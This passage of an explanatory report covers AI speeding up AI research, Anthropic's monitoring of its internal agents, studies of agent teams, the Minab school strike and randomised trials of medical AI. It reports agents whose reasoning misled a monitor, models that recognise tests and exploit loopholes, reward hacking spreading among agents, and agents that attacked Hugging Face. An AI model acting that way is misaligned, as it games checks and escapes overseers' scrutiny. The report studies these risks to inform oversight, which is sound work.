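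The companies may also disagree less about speed than they seem to. In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). If the remaining problems are getting harder, AI could be contributing a great deal without speeding up overall progress.

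### Whether research is getting faster

Writing code much faster does not speed up research by the same amount. Suppose a project needs five days of coding and five days of other work, such as choosing ideas and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding 45 times faster, the project still takes just over five days, so the research goes slightly less than twice as fast. One participant in a discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, described a similar experience with products. Faster coding made it possible to test more ideas, but good ones turned up about as often as before.

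The best outside evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. METR examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

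The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a reasonable motive, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but it means outsiders can't check the estimate properly and have to rely on METR's judgement.

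Anthropic had already given the public a more reassuring version of its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate on that figure, but most readers would probably have imagined a speedup well below two.

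The difference matters because companies tie precautions to thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February report found that a staff survey about AI's usefulness gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and question wording, and noted that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

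AI progress can speed up without AI improving itself. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability, and found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. The speed-up began around April 2024, when AI wrote only a small part of the leading companies' code. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, arrived at roughly the same time. A new training method can also double the pace, which is a reason to treat METR's 80 percent as tentative.

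Most of this evidence comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check, and AI does worse on open-ended work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that wrote a paper good enough to pass peer review at a workshop, but workshops usually accept less finished work than the main conferences. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

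Whether the acceleration continues depends partly on the returns to research effort, which economists call *r*. Better AI has the effect of enlarging the research workforce, but each advance tends to take more work than the last. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

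Researchers need computing power for experiments, and Chan and colleagues think that if the experiments have to grow along with the largest models, better software alone could not produce an explosion of this kind. Training a model can also take three months or more, which might slow progress. They judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but are probably getting close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and expects that it would probably go very badly. But extending the trend from 26 percent to 100 percent assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first, and people usually automate the easy ones first.

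### How Anthropic supervises its agents

About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to company figures in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or over 370 a second. An automated system screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

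At ten seconds each, checking a billion decisions by hand would take about 17,000 people working full time for a month. So Anthropic uses a second automated system to look through completed work. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and roughly the 50 most serious go to a human reviewer.

It is hard to say whether 50 transcripts are too few, since most of the flagged ones may be harmless and people might learn little from reading more. But the review depends on the automated system ranking the right 50 at the top. An agent's reasoning could mislead that system, as happened with Mythos 5, and adding more human reviewers after the ranking would not correct the error.

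Safety research received about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July, and 12 percent of the computing for research that AI carried out itself. These figures are probably low, because Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. Safety research also tends to need less computing than training large models, and a valuable discovery could take very little. A company could also double the percentage without making anyone safer.

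For now, AI companies decide most of what the public learns about their AI. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants to reduce the gap between what leading labs know and what the public knows. The company plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it, with access similar to its own risk staff's. OpenAI said in September that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and released the first six.

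### How quickly governments can respond

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may therefore lock in bad rules, and those that wait may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues also found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, but most such measures were still voluntary.

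The report is an example of the problem. More than 100 experts helped produce it, with advisers from over 30 countries. When it came out in February 2026, it said AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Later that year, Chan and colleagues wrote that the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days. The two statements use different standards of reliability, but anyone planning around the February figure would soon have needed a new one.

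The EU's AI Act took more than three years to come into force, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to August 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft written mainly for narrower systems. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, call this lag between technology and law the "pacing problem". They surveyed 29 European specialists in AI policy in 2024, who broadly agreed that a law's ability to keep up would depend more on enforcement than on its scope or technical wording. The panel was small and included few people from industry, but its answer makes sense, because a flexible law does little good if regulators lack the staff to apply it.

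Public bodies have far less money than the companies they examine. The taskforce that became the UK's AI Security Institute started in 2023 with £100 million. Chan and colleagues write that frontier companies are investing a larger share of US GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Testing a model costs much less than creating it, so public bodies don't need to match that spending. But they need access to the models and staff who understand them, and AI companies compete for the same staff.

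The law also lets inspectors see little of what happens before release. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use their most capable systems internally, and that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover this use or don't say what companies must report. The UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, indicates that oversight is also getting technically harder.

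In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei estimated that even the early steps governments were taking lagged AI's progress by at least a year. Anthropic had previously supported laws, including one in California, that required companies to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei now wanted rules closer to those the United States applies to aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained above a set level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block any model that failed.

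Amodei argued that such a law would have been premature in 2023 or 2024, because nobody knew exactly which risks to test for. He has a point, since a rule that targets the wrong risks can create a lot of paperwork without addressing the danger. But if lawmakers wait until the danger is visible, they start late, and Congress may then take several years to pass the law.

### Agents that work in groups

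Most safety tests examine one model at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in large teams. Three studies from November 2026 suggest that good results for a single agent do not always hold for a group.

Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating continued on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

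Copying could turn a rare fault into a common one. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent has a 44 percent chance of copying any cheat it sees. If two other agents see each cheat, each cheat leads to 0.88 new ones on average and the behaviour dies out. If three see it, the average is 1.32 and the behaviour spreads. (Vaid's 44 percent describes agents with at least one cheating neighbour, so the real threshold may be different.) Restricting what agents can see of each other's work might therefore help as much as making each agent more honest. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also joined in after reading what others had posted, which makes it more believable that the result holds outside an experiment.

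*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examines why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams did less checking and were more likely to ignore or deflect problems. Naming one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification helped, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

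These remedies take little effort and don't require a different model, so the result supports the view that risk depends on oversight. It is also a reason to be cautious about using AI to check AI, because adding reviewers can make each one less careful. A company that counted its reviewing agents would think its oversight had improved even if it hadn't.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, 2026) found that, in four simulated settings where people shared resources, groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. This resembles overgrazing on a common pasture, where each farmer gains by adding another cow until there is no grass left. An agent can serve its user faithfully and still add to the damage, so aligning agents with individual users would not prevent it. A single shared agent avoids the conflict, but everyone then depends on whoever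 controls it.

All three studies used artificial tasks, and people who run real teams of agents can change the setup when something goes wrong. The studies are good evidence that testing agents separately is not enough, but they don't show how often groups of agents cause harm in ordinary use.

### The school strike in Minab

In war, a shortage of time to check can kill people directly. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled military system made by Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

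The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

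A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That alone doesn't prove that anyone rushed, because fifty teams working around the clock would have had 72 minutes for each target. But human approval is only a useful check if the person has the time and information to say no. Someone who approves a target using an old satellite image makes the final decision, but may lack the information needed to reject it.

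Armies also made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed outdated maps. If old intelligence fully explains the Minab strike, a slower campaign might have hit the school too. The case would support the claim about pace if investigators found that the number of targets left too little time to update the intelligence or follow up the warnings. Reports of ignored warnings suggest this but don't prove it.

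### The case that people set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will soon advance faster than society can adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish new AI methods from the products people build with them and from the slow spread of those products through the economy. Methods can improve suddenly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, as electricity's did. Factories gained little from electric power for almost 40 years, until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around it.

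"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI spreads especially slowly in dangerous uses, because mistakes can do serious harm and regulators step in. Its main example is a tool made by the medical software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly detected sepsis that doctors had already noticed. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. Many people can also use AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

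This is a strong objection to treating benchmark scores as a measure of social change, but it is less convincing about danger. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks come mainly from deploying AI, so faster progress in methods does not matter much in itself. But AI companies use their newest models in their own research almost immediately, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. What happens inside a few companies can therefore harm a society even if it is slow to adopt AI.

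Slow adoption doesn't guarantee good checks, either. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, nine years before the war on Iran. That fits the essay's timescale, but officials still accused people of relying on AI too much.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, with more emphasis on how powerful AI may become. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously, and tested for it by asking frontier agents to carry out open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on such work and on tasks with checkable answers.

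They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. They think slowing change can give institutions time to reform, but the institutions have to use it. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. This partly answers the pace claim, because a society that recovers well can tolerate more errors than one that has to catch them all beforehand. Resilience helps much less against irreversible harm.

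AI can also speed up defence, and Anthropic's automated screening already does more checking than any human workforce could. Chan and colleagues think this works best in digital fields such as cybersecurity, where software can carry out both attack and defence quickly. Defence is harder in biology because, although AI could help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Chan and colleagues also regard reliable oversight of AI by AI as an unsolved problem. The gap may therefore close in some fields while it widens in others.

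### What the figures leave out

These numbers cover actions screened, transcripts flagged and computing used, but they don't directly measure oversight capacity. The important questions are what share of serious errors the checks catch and how long that takes. In airport security, for example, ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had got mock weapons or explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Statistics on how many passengers the screeners had checked would not have revealed this. AI companies could similarly plant known faults in their agents' work and publish how many their monitors find.

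The available figures also come from very few sources. Anthropic and Google have reported on themselves, using measures they chose, and neither company's figures represent Chinese developers or the businesses that use AI agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that AI technology has advanced faster than many of the frameworks for evaluating and governing it, but there is no common unit for measuring the difference.

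The pace claim is about whether the gap is growing, which a single snapshot can't show. Fifty human reviews a week for 30,000 agents might be enough if the automated checks are good. If Anthropic later runs 300,000 agents and people still read 50 transcripts a week, those checks will need to be much better, and outsiders will need evidence that they are.

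## Benefits in medicine

People who want AI to advance quickly often point to medicine, where it might one day cure diseases that kill millions. Medicine also has better evidence than most fields, because researchers can run randomised trials, which assign people by chance to the new treatment or the usual one. By late 2026 they had run such trials of AI in breast screening, colonoscopy, primary care and drug development. The results are encouraging but much more modest than the forecasts, and most measure things that ought to improve health, such as finding more tumours, rather than health itself.

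### Breast screening in Sweden

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. In MASAI, the breast screening trial it describes, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara sorted the X-rays by risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk ones and two read the rest, with suspicious areas marked for them.

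| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first four rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). With AI, radiologists found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened and did 44 percent fewer readings. False alarms hardly changed, at 772 with AI and 765 without.

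Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 had not spread into surrounding tissue. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible, but a small tumour that hasn't spread could be either a dangerous cancer caught early or a harmless one.

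A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and which appear before the next appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported about 82 with AI and 93 without. The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI screening "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rate more than 20 percent higher than the rate without AI. The data were compatible with anything from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so AI screening narrowly met this standard. It may well have prevented some interval cancers, but the difference could also be due to chance.

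Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers in the trial, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or never found at all. The trial could not show whether finding them early saves lives, because that would take many more years of follow-up. The saving in work depends on the Swedish practice of having each X-ray read twice. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each X-ray, AI would save much less work.

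### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship, rather than a doctor. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during each visit. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one comes with advice, and the officer must read a red one before continuing. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. She followed the advice in a yellow alert to check his heart and heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

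The first large study covered 39,849 visits in 2025, and about half of Penda's clinicians used the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent doctors who reviewed visit notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors when clinicians used the tool. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. At those rates, Penda would avoid diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000.

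Patients' reports were less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employees of Penda, OpenAI and the county government wrote the study, and Penda and OpenAI had an interest in the tool's success.

A stricter trial followed, with researchers from the Kenya Medical Research Institute and British universities as well as Penda. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes death and symptoms that don't go away. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the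 group without it (2.0 percent).

The raw figures are slightly worse with AI, and the 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that NPR reported appears only after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Such uneven splits can make simple totals misleading if patients at some clinics do worse whoever treats them, so the adjustment is reasonable. But the adjusted odds of failure with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial doesn't show that patients benefited.

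However, a panel of doctors was more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan in an officer's notes appropriate when the officer had AI. Some of this improvement may reflect better writing rather than better care, because an officer who gets prompts will write more down. The trial found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics for fever or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure.

The officers also didn't take all the good advice. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, the panel rated 92 percent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only a fifth of these cases and ignored it in almost a quarter. In 72 percent of cases, the panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified. An earlier version of the tool, which clinicians had to open themselves, was used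 in only about 60 percent of visits. Korom and colleagues conclude that putting AI into practice is now a bigger obstacle than the quality of the models.

There are good reasons to expect more benefit elsewhere. Penda already audits its clinicians' work, so there may have been less to improve than in an ordinary public clinic, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so even a small improvement in health would be worth having. A co-author told NPR that proving such an improvement would take a trial of about 139,000 people, because treatment failures are so rare in primary care.

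The results apply to AI that advises a trained person. In a comment on 2026 studies of chatbots that patients use directly, UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* advises people not to rely on public chatbots for a diagnosis or to decide how urgently they need care. Patients often leave out important details that clinicians learn to ask for. This advice may not last, since better models could learn to get these details too. It also matters less to someone who has no clinician to ask.

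### From a target to a drug

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) gradually scars the lungs and eventually kills. More than three million people have it. Existing drugs slow the damage but don't reverse it. Rentosertib, an IPF drug that the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine developed with AI, shows which parts of drug development AI can shorten.

Developers first look for a *target*, usually a protein that helps drive the disease. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* (2025) explains how the company's software analysed biological data, research papers and grant applications, and ranked a protein called TNIK highest. Other scientists had studied TNIK as a target for cancer drugs, but nobody had tried targeting it to treat fibrosis.

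The developers then need a molecule that blocks the target, and programs that predict the shapes of proteins can help them find one. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the company used AI to generate molecules that would bond to a particular part of TNIK and fill a deep pocket beside it. Laboratory and animal experiments then showed how the molecules affected living tissue. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from the target to a molecule worth preparing for human trials.

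Insilico Medicine says its projects now take an average of 13 months to reach this point, compared with two and a half to four years across the industry. The company has an obvious interest in a favorable comparison. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that the 18-month figure and a reported cost of about $150,000 come from the industry itself.

Human trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in a small number of people, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit and a suitable dose, and phase 3 tests the drug in many more patients. Rentosertib passed a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers. The company then ran a phase 2a trial at 22 sites in China, where 71 patients took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Doctors measured how much air each patient could force out after a deep breath. This volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres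 in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the 17 on placebo.

The trial was designed mainly to test safety, and these groups are very small. A rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a difference of about 119 millilitres, with a slightly larger margin of error. In one placebo patient, two breathing measurements before treatment differed by more than 600 millilitres. An error of 600 millilitres in one patient would change the average of a group of 17 by about 35 millilitres. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* describes the quality-of-life results as "largely inconclusive". Rentosertib is therefore promising but unproven, and several other drugs for this disease have failed in late-stage trials over the past decade.

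On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial. More than three years had passed since the phase 2a trial began enrolling patients, over twice as long as it took to get from target to molecule. AI can help choose trial sites, find suitable patients and draft documents, but it can't shorten a 12-week treatment period.

Suppose discovery takes four years and testing takes eight. If AI cuts discovery to one year, the whole process falls from 12 years to 9, only a quarter less. AI could help more by choosing better targets. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, often because they don't work well enough. If AI raised the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. A good phase 3 result for rentosertib would be some evidence that AI can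 pick targets well, although one drug can't establish a success rate.

### Sepsis alerts and lost skills

Some medical AI has done much worse in hospitals than its developers expected. The best-known case is Epic's sepsis tool. It missed two thirds of the 2,552 sepsis cases in a study of 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. The tool raised alerts for 18 percent of patients, so only about one alert in eight was correct.

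The tool had looked more accurate in Epic's own tests, partly because they defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a Michigan researcher said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which don't reliably show when a patient became ill. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool anyway, and many never checked how well it worked on their own patients.

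Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version beat the first on every measure at every site. When it was set to catch 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old one.

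Even a fairly accurate tool produces many false alarms when a disease is rare. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis had sepsis. The new version caught 25 of them, missed 16, and raised false alarms for about 160 others. Staff who see this many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of the predictions but didn't measure whether earlier alerts saved lives.

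More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's tool in August 2025, three years after Epic released a better one. The tool is a fairly simple statistical model, so its failure is weak evidence about what frontier models can do. But the case shows that hospitals can adopt a tool before anyone has tested it properly and keep it after something better is available.

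AI can also make doctors worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer, and AI can point out possible ones on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. They found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

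Perhaps the doctors had come to rely on the system, but the study wasn't designed to settle this. The patients before and after differed in some ways, and the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The doctors also didn't find fewer advanced adenomas or cancers. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* (2025) gives the detection rate with AI as 25.3 percent, which was also below the earlier rate without it. This suggests something besides lost skill had changed, such as the mix of patients.

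The evidence that AI helps doctors while they use it is stronger. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients, compared with 36.7 percent for doctors without it. Zhou's hospital at Stanford saw no improvement in a three-month test and stopped using its system. In 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against such systems because it had very little evidence about whether they prevent cancer or deaths.

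If doctors do lose skill, a hospital may still get better results overall as long as the AI system works. The loss would matter when the system fails or when someone has to judge whether it is right, because a doctor who can no longer find adenomas unaided is unlikely to notice when the system misses them.

### Whether AI could cure most major diseases in ten years

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He has personal reasons to want this, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argued the case more fully in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), but there the 5 to 10 years began only once AI surpassed Nobel prizewinners in most fields. He imagined millions of copies of such a system planning and directing experiments, and making 50 to 100 years of biological progress in that time.

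AI's recent success in mathematics makes the first half of this argument more believable, since it shows that models can produce original ideas. But a new drug has to be tested in people, which takes much longer than checking a proof by computer. If AI produced a thousand excellent drug candidates tomorrow, hospitals would not have enough suitable patients, staff or money to test them all at once.

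Amodei's answer in the 2024 essay was that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that drugs with large effects get through much faster. Statistics support him on the size of trials. Suppose a share *p*₁ of patients die without a drug and *p*₂ die with it. By the usual standards (a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs about

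*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many.

| Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 1,560 |
| 50% | 40% | 384 |
| 50% | 25% | 55 |

A small trial could therefore be enough to show that a drug cures a disease that kills quickly. Researchers can also redesign trials to save time. In 2020, Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several COVID-19 treatments at once against a shared comparison group. Within about three months, it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest patients. Vaccine makers ran phases of testing in parallel and started manufacturing before they had results.

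These methods work less well for other diseases. COVID-19 trials were quick partly because infections were common and patients recovered or died within weeks. A drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease might need years to show any effect, even if it works well. Small trials also often miss rare harms. Researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 in 1,000 patients.

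Researchers can save time by measuring an early sign of benefit instead of waiting for the final outcome. In the rentosertib trial, for example, a blood protein linked to scarring fell as patients' breathing improved, so future trials might use it to predict who will benefit. But early signs can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a trial showed that patients taking them were more likely to die. AI might learn to predict such effects from data on how the body works, but researchers would still need trials to check its predictions.

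The forecast also leaves little time for failed attempts. If discovery takes one year and testing takes six, a project that starts now will finish in late 2033. If the drug fails, a second attempt at the same speed would end in 2040. Curing most major diseases by 2036 would therefore require either much faster trials or a first-attempt success rate far above any that drug developers have achieved. Both could happen for some diseases, particularly those where a large effect shows up quickly, but they seem unlikely for most.

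A cure also has to reach patients. Doctors have been able to cure most cases of tuberculosis for more than half a century, yet it still kills over a million people a year, mainly because many patients are diagnosed late or can't complete months of treatment. AI could help with this even without finding new treatments. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor who wasn't involved in the Penda trial, told NPR that he was most excited about AI giving more people timely access to care, for example by saving clinicians time on notes so they can see more patients.

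### The benefits so far, in numbers

The trials' results are easier to compare as rates per 1,000 people or visits.

| Use of AI | Improvement per 1,000 | Effect on health per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | 1.4 more cancers found | 0.2 fewer interval cancers, possibly chance |
| AI Consult | Diagnostic errors in 55 fewer visits, treatment errors in 72 fewer | 5 fewer treatment failures (range: 13 fewer to 1 more) |
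| Colonoscopy | 80 more people with an adenoma found | Unknown |

If a country screened a million women and got the same results as Sweden, radiologists would find about 1,400 more cancers and do about 920,000 fewer readings. Penda handles roughly 400,000 visits a year, so the central estimate is about 2,000 fewer treatment failures a year, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. The errors avoided at Penda can't simply be added together, because one visit can contain several.

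None of these studies showed a fall in deaths. The Penda trial recorded only six deaths, far too few for a comparison, and MASAI would have to follow its participants for much longer to detect a difference. Any estimate of lives saved therefore has to assume how many of the extra cancers and adenomas would have become fatal. No trial has yet shown that rentosertib saves lives. In the phase 2a trial, 54 people took it for 12 weeks, and the phase 3 trial has only just begun.

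## Benefits in science

Research in most fields means proposing possible answers and then checking them. AI can propose answers much faster, as it did with drug candidates, but the benefit to science also depends on the checking. Suppose a model gets one answer right in a thousand attempts. The model is still very useful if a cheap test rejects every wrong answer, but a test that lets through 2 percent of them leaves one right answer among about 20 wrong ones that look just as good.

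The time a check takes varies enormously. These are rough figures:

| What AI produces | How people check it | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| A formal mathematical proof | Computer programs go through every step | Hours to a day |
| A ten-day weather forecast | Forecasters compare it with the weather that follows | Ten days |
| The shape of a protein | Laboratories work out the shape by experiment | Months or longer |
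| A new material | Chemists make it, identify it and test its uses | Weeks to years |
| A paper on an open question | Experts judge it and others try to repeat the work | Days to years |

### The shapes of proteins

Proteins carry out most of the tasks in living cells, and what a protein can do depends largely on its shape. Each is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, folded in a particular way. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the folded shape by experiment can take months or years.

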